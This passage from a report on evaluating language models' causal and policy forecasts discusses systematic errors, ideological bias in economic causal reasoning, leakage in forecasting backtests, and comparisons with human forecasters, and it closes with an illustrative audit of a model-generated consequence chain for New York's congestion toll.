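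A majority vote over the ten runs only raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive direction questions from 69 to 71.9 percent, so most of the errors were systematic. He attributes them to stable but incorrect beliefs about causes. He also argues that models have learned about the relevant studies but fail to use them, because accuracy was unrelated to how often other researchers had cited a study. This is weak evidence, since there were only 40 cases, all chosen for being well known. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) more directly supports the idea that models fail to use information they have. When the evidence in a prompt contradicted common sense, the model's internal state could match the evidence even when its yes/no answer did not.

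The wording of He's questions may explain some of the errors too. The direction questions are about what would have happened if the policy had not been in place. In one case, fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare made them late more often, so the correct answer is "decrease". A model will answer "increase" if it follows the intuition that fines reduce lateness, but also if it has learned the study's result and misses the word "not". Either mistake could recur in every run. Misreading would also help explain why models got more than a quarter of the other 18 cases wrong when asked directly. An evaluator could tell the two mistakes apart by also asking what happened with the policy in place.

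### The daycare fine

The daycare question was among the hardest, with 39 percent of answers correct. It comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten daycare centres in Haifa, Israel. Six centres, selected at random, introduced a small fine for parents who came at least ten minutes late. Late arrivals almost doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time and now felt they were paying for extra care.

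A model that learned from this case that fines backfire would make a different systematic error. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has this effect. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, where late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96 after the town introduced penalties. The town had consulted parents first, and its penalties rose with income and with the length of the delay. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, recreated the Haifa study as a survey about hypothetical situations and found that fines reduced how late people expected to be.

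The correct answer to He's question is therefore the result for Haifa in 1998, though the prompt gives only the country and year. A model can give the wrong answer for Haifa and still be right about most other daycare fines. For New York's congestion charge, the ordinary expectation that people buy less of something when its price rises would have been correct.

He's test is also small. Only eight counter-intuitive cases ask for a direction, so one unusual case can change the average considerably. He chose the categories, then had three people predict the results. They were right 63 to 65 percent of the time, and their agreement was only fair (Fleiss' kappa of 0.32), so readers may disagree about which results are surprising. GPT-5.2 scored 94.5 percent on the counter-intuitive direction questions, so a model can do well on such cases.

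### More reasoning and more models

Letting a model reason for longer makes errors rarer, but the remaining errors may be more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, using five sets of mathematics, science and general questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. But reasoning cut the share of questions the model usually got wrong from 37 to 14 percent. Reasoning is clearly worth using, but agreement among repeated runs is poor evidence that an answer is right.

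Asking several models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Errors matched more often among more accurate models.

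### Findings that favour one political side

Political assumptions could also cause systematic errors. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) reports that when models evaluate economic policies, they give more weight to low unemployment, low inequality and low environmental harm than to growth or low debt. Such a preference is not itself an error, since a model that holds it can still correctly predict that a charge will clean the air and reduce sales.

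*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, by much of the team behind EconCausal, tests the predictions themselves. Four language models read every EconCausal triplet without its published sign and stated which sign a supporter of government intervention would expect and which a supporter of free markets would. The majority answers for the two sides differed on 1,056 triplets, including one on the effect of a minimum wage on employment. Two economics professors checked 126 of the classifications; one accepted 94 percent and the other 98 percent.

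The published result matched the intervention side in 507 of the contested triplets, the market side in 371 and neither side in 178. The researchers compared the accuracy of 20 models on the 878 triplets where it matched one side.

| Models | Intervention side right | Market side right | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | 8.5 points |
| 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | 14.2 points |

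Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the result favoured intervention. Of the other three, Claude Opus 4.6 was less accurate on those results by 3.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash by less than one. When the researchers tried five other prompts on 16 of the models, with three runs each, the average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for open ones, so it was not random noise.

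Models also did worse on contested triplets in general. Closed models were right on 60.8 percent of the 1,056 contested triplets, compared with 74.5 percent of the uncontested ones. Some of this difference may have little to do with politics. The averages imply that closed models were right on only about a fifth of the 178 contested triplets that matched neither side, and on about 69 percent of the other 878.

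#### Difficulty and field

The researchers tested whether the gap arose because results that favoured markets were harder to predict. They had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each triplet from 1 to 5, then paired triplets from opposite sides that had the same rating and came from the same field of economics. With the 352 matched triplets on each side, the average gap over all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

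The difficulty ratings are an imperfect control, because GPT-5 mini, which made them, saw the published sign and was itself one of the 20 models, with a gap of 9.7 points. If it rated results as harder because they contradicted its expectations, the matching removed some of the bias that the researchers wanted to measure. If it overlooked real difficulty on the market side, the gap that remains after matching is too large.

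The gap was 20.2 points in health care, 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, and 1.0 in trade, though only 38 triplets concerned trade. None of the seven fields was transport, so a city can't look up the likely bias for a congestion charge.

#### The lean in the answer key

The intervention side was right in 57.7 percent of the 878 triplets and the market side in 42.3 percent. A forecaster with no political views could learn this pattern and produce a gap. Suppose the forecaster knows 32 percent of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing the intervention side 57.7 percent of the time. The forecaster's accuracy is then

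intervention side right: 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.577 = 0.71

market side right: 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.423 = 0.61

The 20 models averaged 0.70 and 0.60. Of their answers that matched either side, 59.5 percent matched the intervention side, close to that side's share of the answer key. The gap could therefore arise without political preference if the models had learned which results are more common in economics papers. An evaluator could test this by checking whether the gap is largest in the fields where the answer key leans most to one side.

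Even with this explanation, the gap is harmful, because a city still gets worse predictions when the market side happens to be right. The published results may also favor one side for reasons unrelated to the policies' effects, such as which questions economists choose to study.

Researchers disagree about whether their own politics affects their results. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) analysed an experiment in which 71 teams used the same data to study a question about immigration, and reported that the teams' findings tended to follow their views on immigration policy. Auspurg and Brüderl reply in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that the association depends on a coding error that excluded 80 contrary data points from four teams.

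### Balancing the test

An evaluator can't detect either bias from overall accuracy. A model that always follows intuition scores 90 percent on a test with 90 obvious findings and 10 surprising ones, but 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of each. The same applies to political sides, and a test needs both kinds of balance at once. If every surprising finding were also a failed government policy, a model that followed intuition would look the same as one that trusted governments too much. For transport policy, the four groups might contain findings like these:

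| | Favours intervention | Favours markets |
|---|---|---|
| Matches intuition | A charge cleans the air | A charge drives customers away from shops |
| Contradicts intuition | A charge brings more customers to shops | A driving ban puts more cars on the road |

The correct labels need balancing too, or a model can score well by always giving the same answer, as it could on He's yes/no questions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found a similar pattern in two models voting on Swiss referenda. They voted "no" on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A test with only progressive proposals would have made these models look conservative, although they seem to have opposed change of any kind.

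The evaluator should then count errors by direction. If a model makes 20 errors on a balanced test, 10 towards each side, it has no visible lean. If 18 are towards one side and 2 towards the other, its accuracy is the same, but a model equally likely to err in either direction would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 2,500 such tests.

On an unbalanced test, this count can mislead. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* scores error direction as the number of errors towards intervention minus the number towards markets, as a percentage of all errors. A model that was equally accurate on both sides, and always chose the opposite side when wrong, would score

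100 × (371 − 507) / 878 = −15.5

The score would suggest a lean towards markets only because the intervention side had more triplets to get wrong. The score was positive for 15 of the 20 models on the full set and for 18 on the matched set, which had 352 triplets per side.

Balanced tests also have to be large. An evaluator needs about 350 independent questions on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between 70 and 60 percent accuracy in a single model. Repeating eight questions a thousand times would measure the model's answers to those eight more precisely, but it would not test any new policies.

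A planner can judge a model's individual predictions better once the evaluator knows its accuracy on each side. Suppose a model always picks one of two sides, and is right on 70 of 100 findings that favour intervention and 60 of 100 that favour markets. It picks the intervention side 70 + 40 = 110 times and is right in 64 percent of those cases. It picks the market side 60 + 30 = 90 times and is right in 67 percent. Its market predictions, which go against its lean, are therefore slightly more reliable. But if the intervention side is right 57.7 percent of the time, as in the contested triplets, its intervention predictions are more reliable, at 70 percent compared with 59 percent for its market predictions. The planner therefore also needs to know how often each side is right about transport policy.

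## Predictive accuracy: comparing forecasts with what happened

Most of the tests so far compare a model's answers with something people had already written, such as a government's list of indicators, an expert's graph or a published finding. The model may have been trained on that text, or may have the same gaps and errors. When a model predicts something that hasn't happened yet, the outcome can't be in its training data, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing anyone finds the chain. Comparing predictions with later outcomes is therefore the strongest test of a consequence chain, but it also takes the longest.

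A testable forecast needs a date showing that it was made before the outcome was known, and an outcome that two people would measure in the same way. If it predicts the effect of a congestion charge, it also needs a method for estimating traffic without the charge, chosen before anyone sees the results. For example, on 1 March 2027 a model might give a 70 percent probability that a charge will reduce weekday traffic into the city centre by at least 5 percent in its first year, compared with an estimate based on three similar cities. "The charge will cut traffic" is too vague to score. The answer must also be absent from the model's training data and input.

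### How answers leak

New models appear every few months, so waiting a year for each result is impractical. Researchers therefore often use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events, supposedly without access to the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways information about the outcomes can reach the model anyway.

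The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Suppose an evaluator in 2026 includes only questions whose answers are already known, and one asks whether a city will abolish its congestion charge before 2035. The answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a "no" until 2035. Paleka and colleagues examined two existing sets of forecasting questions and found this flaw in at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one and 10 percent in the other. Evaluators can avoid it by keeping only questions that would have been settled by the date of the test, whatever the answer.

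Search tools can also reveal later information, even when the evaluator restricts results by date. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and today's search engines may rank old pages by what later turned out to matter. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the top results were about American politics, although the date had no strong political meaning until January 2021.

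Developers publish a model's training cutoff, the date its training data is supposed to end, to tell users when answers may be out of date. They don't guarantee that the data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of their meeting, 15 November. The date could have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. The safe limit for testing forecasts is the model's release date, because the model can't have been trained on later events.

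A model can also copy other people's forecasts. If a city's impact assessment predicts a 12 percent fall in traffic, a model that repeats the figure is as accurate as the city's planners but adds nothing. Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving the model the human forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it.

Older studies of how well models predict experiments are hard to interpret for these reasons. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) described 276 economics experiments to a GPT model and asked it to choose between the true conclusion, its opposite and a statement that there was no relationship. The model was right 78 percent of the time, but it could have read most of the papers, which appeared in leading journals between 2000 and 2024.

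### Lucky forecasters

Without any leakage, a test can still rank a reckless forecaster above a careful one. The usual score for a probability is the Brier score,

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a test has 20 questions about a city's charge, and all of them depend on whether the mayor, who has an even chance, wins the next election. A forecaster who honestly answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. One who assumes that the mayor will win scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. That averages 0.5, which is much worse, but in half of all such tests the gambler comes top with a perfect score.

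When many models compete, the winner may well be one whose assumptions happened to come true. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods. For consequence chains, checking twenty effects of one policy therefore provides much less evidence of accuracy than checking one effect from each of twenty policies.

### Forecasting results from study plans

Vivalt ran the most careful test so far of whether models can forecast the size of causal effects. Economists who plan an experiment often file a description in a public registry before they have results. Vivalt collected such plans for studies whose findings first became public in 2026, turned them into questions, and had six models forecast the answers without web access. One question was how a set of pricing schemes would change the probability that a shop visitor buys something.

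The plans of 39 studies yielded 14,103 questions. For most, the finished paper contained no matching result, or none that could be converted to a common scale, the standard deviation (SD). After further checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. The SD measures how much an outcome varies between people. If half of a city's commuters drive, the SD of driving is 0.5, so an effect of 0.1 SD is a change of 5 percentage points.

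The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on papers released from May 2026 onward, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 SD, or 2.7 percentage points in the commuting example. The median error was 0.082 SD when every effect was predicted to equal the average effect in the other papers. The table compares mean squared errors on these papers. Its right-hand column covers the 538 questions for which Vivalt could subtract the error caused by sampling noise in the studies.

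| Forecast | Mean squared error | Without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Every model beat both simple rules. GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 39 percent lower than the error from predicting the other papers' average, and 55 percent lower after removing the noise. Its remaining error was still large relative to the effects. By one measure, the typical effect was about 0.20 SD (the square root of 0.038) and GPT-6 Astra's typical error was about 0.12 SD (the square root of 0.015), or about 60 percent as large, although a few badly forecast papers account for much of that error.

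A harder test would compare the model with an analyst who looks up earlier studies of the same intervention. Vivalt approximated such an analyst using an older collection of 635 evaluations of development programmes, predicting each study's result from others on the same intervention and outcome. Adjusted for the larger effects in that collection, the mean squared error of these predictions was 0.035. GPT-6 Astra's error was lower, but with so few papers the difference could be chance (p = 0.12), and the two sets of studies cover different subjects. It is unclear whether a model would forecast the effect of a congestion charge better than someone who had read the evaluations from Stockholm and New York.

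#### Could the models have known?

GPT-6 Astra's reported cutoff is 30 April 2026 and its test papers start in May, so there was no safety margin. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and excluded any paper whose findings had already appeared in a seminar abstract, slides or the press. The models also had to report any result they recalled. They reported none from the 39 studies but some from the papers excluded for earlier disclosure, so the check could detect at least some recalled results.

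The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are even more reassuring. Its training data ended in August 2025, at least eight months before any of the May papers came out, and its squared error was only slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra's. If leaked results had made GPT-6 Astra accurate, Claude Opus 4.6 should have done clearly worse, because its training data was much less likely to include them.

Some plans contained findings from small pilot studies, which are legitimate information but make the task easier. Leaving out the three papers with such plans, out of 21, raised GPT-6 Astra's squared error only from 0.021 to 0.023. Those three papers accounted for 611 of the 862 questions, so the number of questions greatly overstates the amount of independent evidence. This is why Vivalt gave each paper equal weight.

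#### Forecasts of uncertainty

For each effect, the models also gave a range that should contain the published result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result 74.7 to 82.9 percent of the time, close enough to 80 percent that chance could explain the difference. GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained only 65.3 percent of the results. The models' ranges were much better calibrated than the confidence ratings that models in earlier sections gave for single causal links.

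Good calibration does not by itself make a forecaster useful. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives five favourites 10 percent each and the other 95 cardinals 0.5 percent each, and one of the favourites wins. This forecaster is far more informative but looks badly calibrated, because one in five favourites became pope instead of one in ten. The second forecaster still gets the better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first, where lower is better.

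A model could also reach 80 percent coverage by predicting the same wide range for every study. Vivalt therefore checked whether wider ranges went with larger errors, and found that they generally did. A city could use the widths to decide where to spend its evaluation budget. If a model gives a narrow range for the charge's effect on traffic and a wide one for its effect on shop sales, the larger study should probably be of sales.

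### Why a chain is harder

Vivalt's results come from the conditions most favorable to the models, because a study plan specifies the outcome, the people affected and often the date of measurement, which the writer of a consequence chain has to work out alone. A model may accurately forecast a congestion charge's effect on ambulance times when asked about it, but never mention ambulances when asked what the charge will lead to. The models also forecast the total effect of the treatment on each outcome, so a forecast can be accurate even if the model is wrong about every step in between.

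Of the 39 studies, 37 assigned people to treatments at random, which gives a trustworthy estimate of what would have happened without the treatment. Cities don't introduce congestion charges at random, and two estimates of how New York's charge affected air quality were far apart.

The studies also had detailed plans, and Vivalt suggests that such studies may be the easiest to forecast. Errors tended to be smaller when the plan was longer, though the pattern varied between models. A prompt that describes a charge in one sentence, without the price, hours or exemptions, gives a model far less detail than these plans did.

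### Ranking effects and getting their size right

Researchers can have a model play the participants in an experiment and compare the simulated groups, rather than ask it for the effect directly. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on 469 effects from 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the model's training cutoff.

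The predictions were nevertheless systematically too large, which a correlation can't reveal. If three policies reduce driving by 1, 2 and 3 percent and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9 percent, the correlation is 1. The model would help a city choose between the three policies, but it would be a poor basis for a budget. Some of its direction labels would also be wrong. If a change must reach 2.5 percent to matter, the model would label all three policies "decrease" when only the third should have that label.

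Survey experiments measure people's answers, but most policies aim to change behavior. In a second collection, made up of 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments at once), Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations between predicted and measured effects, though these were still comparable to the correlations for pooled expert forecasts.

In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) compared simulated participants with real people in two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They used GPT-4o and four open models, all now old. Without data from the trial itself, the models' predicted vaccination rates were wrong by as much as 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the participants set aside for testing. After training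 on related trials and surveys, the four open models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

The researchers then trained the open models on a pilot sample of one fifth of each trial's participants or villages. The predicted effects became much more sensible, but so did the predictions of methods that use no language model. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

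| Forecast | Sweden, five treatments | Ghana, three treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect from any treatment | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Largest error that sampling noise could plausibly cause | 3.5 | 14.3 |

All the errors are within the noise, so these trials can't distinguish a model that has learned the effects from one that has learned nothing. This doesn't contradict Vivalt, whose models were newer, forecast effects directly and had 21 to 36 papers on which to show an advantage. But a city that checks one forecast against one noisy evaluation has the same problem as Batistoni. If a charge really raises shop sales by 1 percent and the evaluation has a margin of error of 3 points either way, forecasts of −1, 0 and +3 percent could all appear to be confirmed.

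GPT-4o, used without extra training, estimated the Swedish payment's effect at 4.2 points, within half a point of the 4.7 in the test sample. The estimate matched the trial's published figure, which could mean that the paper was in GPT-4o's training data. But that wouldn't guarantee recall, because OLMo 2, one of the open models, failed to reproduce the trial's results even though the trial is in its training data.

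### Five rule changes on a social network

*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary policy-making than experiments in which researchers control the treatments. Part of its NoteHabitat benchmark tests how well models predict what followed five rule changes on Weibo, a Chinese social network that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. One change, in May 2025, introduced payments of 5 to 50 yuan for approved corrections.

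For each change, the models predicted whether four measures would increase, decrease or stay stable. The measures were the number of corrections submitted, the number of people writing them, the number displayed, and the attention they received. The models made separate predictions for the average over days 1 to 14 and over days 29 to 90, answering 40 questions in all. They saw the text of the new rules and up to 90 days of earlier data. Twelve people who knew the correction system answered the same questions.

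| Forecaster | Days 1–14 | Days 29–90 | All 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.700 | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.517 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.533 | 0.250 | 0.392 |
| People (average) | 0.512 | 0.487 | 0.500 |
| Always "increase" | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

GPT-6 Astra was clearly more accurate than both the average person and a rule of always answering "increase", which is right for 16 of the 40 questions. Every other forecaster scored within about 13 points of that rule, with Qwen3.6 slightly below it. Every forecaster except Gemini 3.1 Pro was less accurate for the later period.

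The later period is hard partly because seven of the 20 labels in the answer key changed between the two periods. For example, attention to corrections was stable at first after the payments began, but lower later. Someone who waited two weeks and then predicted that the early pattern would continue would have gotten 13 of the 20 later labels right, or 0.65. GPT-6 Astra did about as well without seeing those two weeks. The changed labels are a good reason to put dates on the nodes of consequence chains.

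#### What the labels measure

Fan and colleagues made the labels by fitting a statistical model to the activity before each change and projecting it forward. If the real average was more than 20 percent above the projection, the label was "increase". There was no comparison group, so the labels also reflect the effects of anything else that happened on Weibo at the time, and the researchers don't claim that the rule changes caused the differences. A forecaster who correctly predicted the effect of the payments could lose marks if a big news story brought in more corrections the same week.

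The researchers also chose 20 percent after looking at how many labels of each kind it produced. That gave them a balanced test, but it means they defined "stable" to suit the benchmark, not by judging which changes matter to Weibo.

Leakage is also possible, because even the last of the five changes took place in October 2025, six months before GPT-6 Astra's reported cutoff. The model is unlikely to have memorized the exact answers, which come from an archive that the researchers compiled themselves, but it could have read that the payments attracted many new contributors. The 40 questions also concern only five changes, and a model that correctly guessed how popular the payments would be could get most of the eight questions about them right.

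#### Daily paths

In a second task, the language models proposed settings for a simulation of Weibo's users. The researchers fitted the simulation to the first 10 or 30 days after each change, then used it to predict the following 20 or 60 days. The predictions barely tracked the actual daily figures. Averaged over the five changes, the correlation between them was between −0.10 and 0.16 for every model and measure. Fan and colleagues conclude that predicting the right direction is little evidence of predicting the right timing.

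The result counts less against the language models than it seems to, because the simulation produced smooth curves, which can't match figures that jump unpredictably from day to day. The error may also come from the simulation rather than from the settings the models proposed. Transport planners rarely need to know whether traffic will be lower on a particular day, but missing a reversal that lasts for weeks would matter much more.

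### How well people forecast

The forecasts of people a model might assist or replace provide a baseline for judging its errors. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts that researchers and others had made on a public platform for predicting study results. The forecasts covered 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the actual effect well, but people generally overestimated its size. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, and expertise in a study's field didn't improve accuracy.

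In the earlier study, people who were more confident were less accurate, but in Vivalt's later test, the models tended to give wider ranges where their errors were larger. The two studies measured confidence in different ways and on different projects, and Vivalt did not collect human forecasts for the 1,459 questions. If the difference is real, a model's stated uncertainty would be more useful to a city than an expert's.

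Experts can also be slow to change their minds. In *Inaccurate Forecasting of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, forecasters were far too optimistic about an intervention that turned out to have no effect, and self-described experts were especially resistant to information that it didn't work. Models already matched experts on some forecasts of this kind in 2024. *Can Large Language Models Help Predict Results from a Complex Behavioural Science Study?*, by Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with 119 experts on one large study. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the experts' pooled forecast.

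For public policy, the natural human baseline is the government's own impact assessment. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 regulations. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of only 3. Their estimates of the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed were often about right, but the totals were wrong because they misjudged how much the rules would achieve. They may therefore have overestimated the benefits too. Officials assessing a congestion charge could similarly estimate the cost of each toll gantry correctly but misjudge how many drivers would stay away.

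Nobody appears to have compared the accuracy of a model's consequence chains with that of official assessments of the same policies once the outcomes were known. So far, the evidence comparing models with people comes from experiments and from five rule changes at one company.

### Forecasts that reach years ahead

Many of the effects that people most want to know about, such as children's health or where families choose to live, take years to appear, but most tests of forecasting cover only weeks. Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) used 464 questions about politics, economics and other events, with an average of 38 days between the forecast and the outcome. The models of that time did worse than expert forecasters. Models have since improved a great deal, and according to a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, cited by Vivalt,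 they have probably caught up with the best human forecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. But that benchmark tests predictions of events, which don't always require understanding causes. For example, someone who knows nothing about the toll's effect can still predict well whether traffic in New York will be lower next July than this July.

Some of the experiments in Vivalt's test ran for a long time. One gave pupils an AI tutor for two school years, and another concerned the news that Brazilians read during the 2022 election. The Brazilian outcome occurred years before the models' training ended, but the paper reporting it was new. The models' training data therefore covered the recent history but not the effect they had to predict. A city deciding on a charge in 2027, however, has to forecast its effects for 2037 without knowing what fuel will cost, how many people will work from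 home or whether cars will drive themselves.

The city can learn little about accuracy over ten years from accuracy over three months, because effects can change in ways that aren't visible in the early results. A forecast that extended the first year's effect would have been too low for Stockholm, where drivers became more sensitive to the charge, and too high for Gothenburg, where they became less sensitive.

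Estimating what would have happened without the policy also gets harder over time. A study of Stockholm's congestion charge can use Gothenburg as a comparison city only until 2013, when Gothenburg introduced its own charge. Over a decade, most possible comparison cities will build a rail line, change their parking rules or go through some upheaval that the charging city does not. The estimate of the charge's effect becomes less certain each year, which makes even a perfect forecast harder to recognise.

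ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so no forecast by a chatbot of its kind is old enough for a ten-year test. In principle, an evaluator could train a model only on text from before 2006, when Stockholm began its congestion charge trial, and ask it what the charge would do over the next decade. The evaluator would have to exclude all later text, including additions to old web pages, and the model would probably be much weaker than current ones because there was far less digital text to learn from. Alternatively, the evaluator could store today's forecasts, with their dates and definitions, and check them when the outcomes are known. By then the city will be using a different model, and a good score for the old one will be only indirect evidence about the new one.

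## An audit of one generated chain, step by step

A city can check much of a chain now, without waiting ten years to see whether it was right. This section illustrates such an audit, set in New York in December 2026, nearly two years after the congestion toll began there. The ten-link chain, the experts and their scores are imaginary, but the evidence about congestion charges is real. A model asked today may have read evaluations of the toll, so the audit tests whether the chain is sound, not whether the model could have predicted the results.

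### Fix the model, the prompt and the output

The auditor records the model's name and version, its settings, the date, the exact prompt and any documents supplied with it. Another run may produce a different chain, and auditing only the best of several would overestimate the model's reliability, so the auditor commits in advance to auditing the first answer.

The prompt describes the toll, which is $9 for cars entering Manhattan at or below 60th Street during the day and $2.25 at night. Drivers who stay on the highways along the rivers pay nothing. The instructions are to write up to ten links, each with an indicator and a label for the direction of change relative to a New York without the toll. A change must be at least 2 percent to count, and "no effect" is an allowed answer.

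In the model's answer, the toll reduces the number of vehicles entering the zone, which speeds up traffic there and reduces fine particles in the air. Children then make fewer visits for acute asthma. The toll also moves people onto buses and subways, which makes buses more crowded, and raises money, which pays for more frequent buses. Shops in the zone lose sales, and traffic outside the zone slows down as drivers go around it.

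### Let the experts write first

A transport economist, a bus driver, a paramedic and a social worker list the indicators they expect the toll to change. They do this before seeing the model's answer, because anyone who has just read "cleaner air" will find it hard to leave off their own list.

Two of their eight indicators, fewer vehicles and money for public transport, are aims that the government named. The other six are traffic speed inside the zone, traffic speed outside it, bus and subway passengers, bus crowding, ambulance travel times and visits from poorer neighbourhoods. The list omits air quality because the federal environmental review, as the NYC Health Department notes, had not predicted a significant change.

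The model flagged both of the government's indicators and four of the other six, so its coverage is 1.0 and its discovery rate is 0.67. Both of the effects it missed appear to be real. Chikish and colleagues found that ambulances became faster. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (Joseph, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) found that visits to Manhattan from the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods fell by 4.3 percent, while visits from richer ones did not change.

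Six of the model's ten flags are on the experts' list, which gives a precision of 0.60. The experts may have forgotten something, so they now read the other four flags along with the evidence. They reject fine particles and asthma, and do not judge shop sales and bus frequency. Precision is therefore between 0.60 and 0.80.

### Grade each link

The auditor writes down the grading rules before looking up any studies. A link is "supported here" if research on New York supports it after allowing for what would have happened without the toll. It is "supported elsewhere" if such research exists only for other cities, and "only plausible" if nobody has tested it. It is "contradicted" if the New York evidence is against it, even if research from another city supports it.

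#### Traffic and passengers

The link from the toll to fewer vehicles is the easiest to grade. The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) found that entries to the zone were down 11 percent from January to October 2025. A June 2026 presentation from the US Transportation Research Board puts the daily reduction at 8 to 14 percent. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati, 2026) compared streets in the zone with Manhattan streets farther north and estimated a much larger fall of 42 percent. Drivers avoiding the toll may have added traffic to the northern streets, which would exaggerate the estimated fall. But if traffic in the zone fell by 11 percent, traffic on the northern streets would have had to rise by 53 percent (0.89/0.583 − 1) to produce that estimate, so something else must explain most of the gap.

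These sources and older research from abroad all agree on the direction. Prajapati's review cites a fall of roughly 20 percent in Stockholm and a comparable one in London after its charge began in 2003. The evidence supports this link, but the 42 percent figure is not a sound basis for predicting revenue or pollution.

The evidence also supports the link to faster traffic in the zone. Cook and colleagues estimate that speeds rose 11 percent. The MTA's figure is 4.6 percent, but it includes the highways that drivers can use without paying. An earlier version of Cook and colleagues' paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, gave 15 percent. An auditor who relied on that version would have recorded the wrong size for the effect, so auditors should date every grade.

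*Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used a forecasting program and data from before the toll began to predict bus and subway ridership without the toll. Actual ridership was 6.0 percent higher than predicted on the subway and 6.4 percent higher on buses. This method counts anything else that changed in 2025, such as more people returning to the office, as an effect of the toll.

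The exact sizes of the increases are uncertain. Li and colleagues also report that bus ridership rose by 11.2 percent inside the zone and 8.0 percent outside it. Both figures are above 6.4 percent, so 6.4 can't be an ordinary average of the two. In the MTA's report, one table shows bus ridership up 13.4 percent across the system, but in another no group of routes grew by more than 8.4 percent. The figures probably differ because ridership was counted in different ways, but they all show an increase, so the grade is "supported here".

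#### Air and asthma

Neither the NYC Health Department nor Cook and colleagues found a clear effect of the toll on air quality. The department looked at fine particles and nitrogen dioxide, which it considers the best indicator of traffic pollution. The MTA's 6.1 percent fall in greenhouse gases is not evidence of cleaner air, because the MTA calculated it from driving data and it concerns different gases.

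The auditor therefore grades the link from less traffic to cleaner air "contradicted". This grade is the most open to dispute, because the monitors could have missed an effect of more than 2 percent. A reviewer who gives this doubt more weight would choose "supported elsewhere", because of the evidence from Stockholm. The auditor records both opinions.

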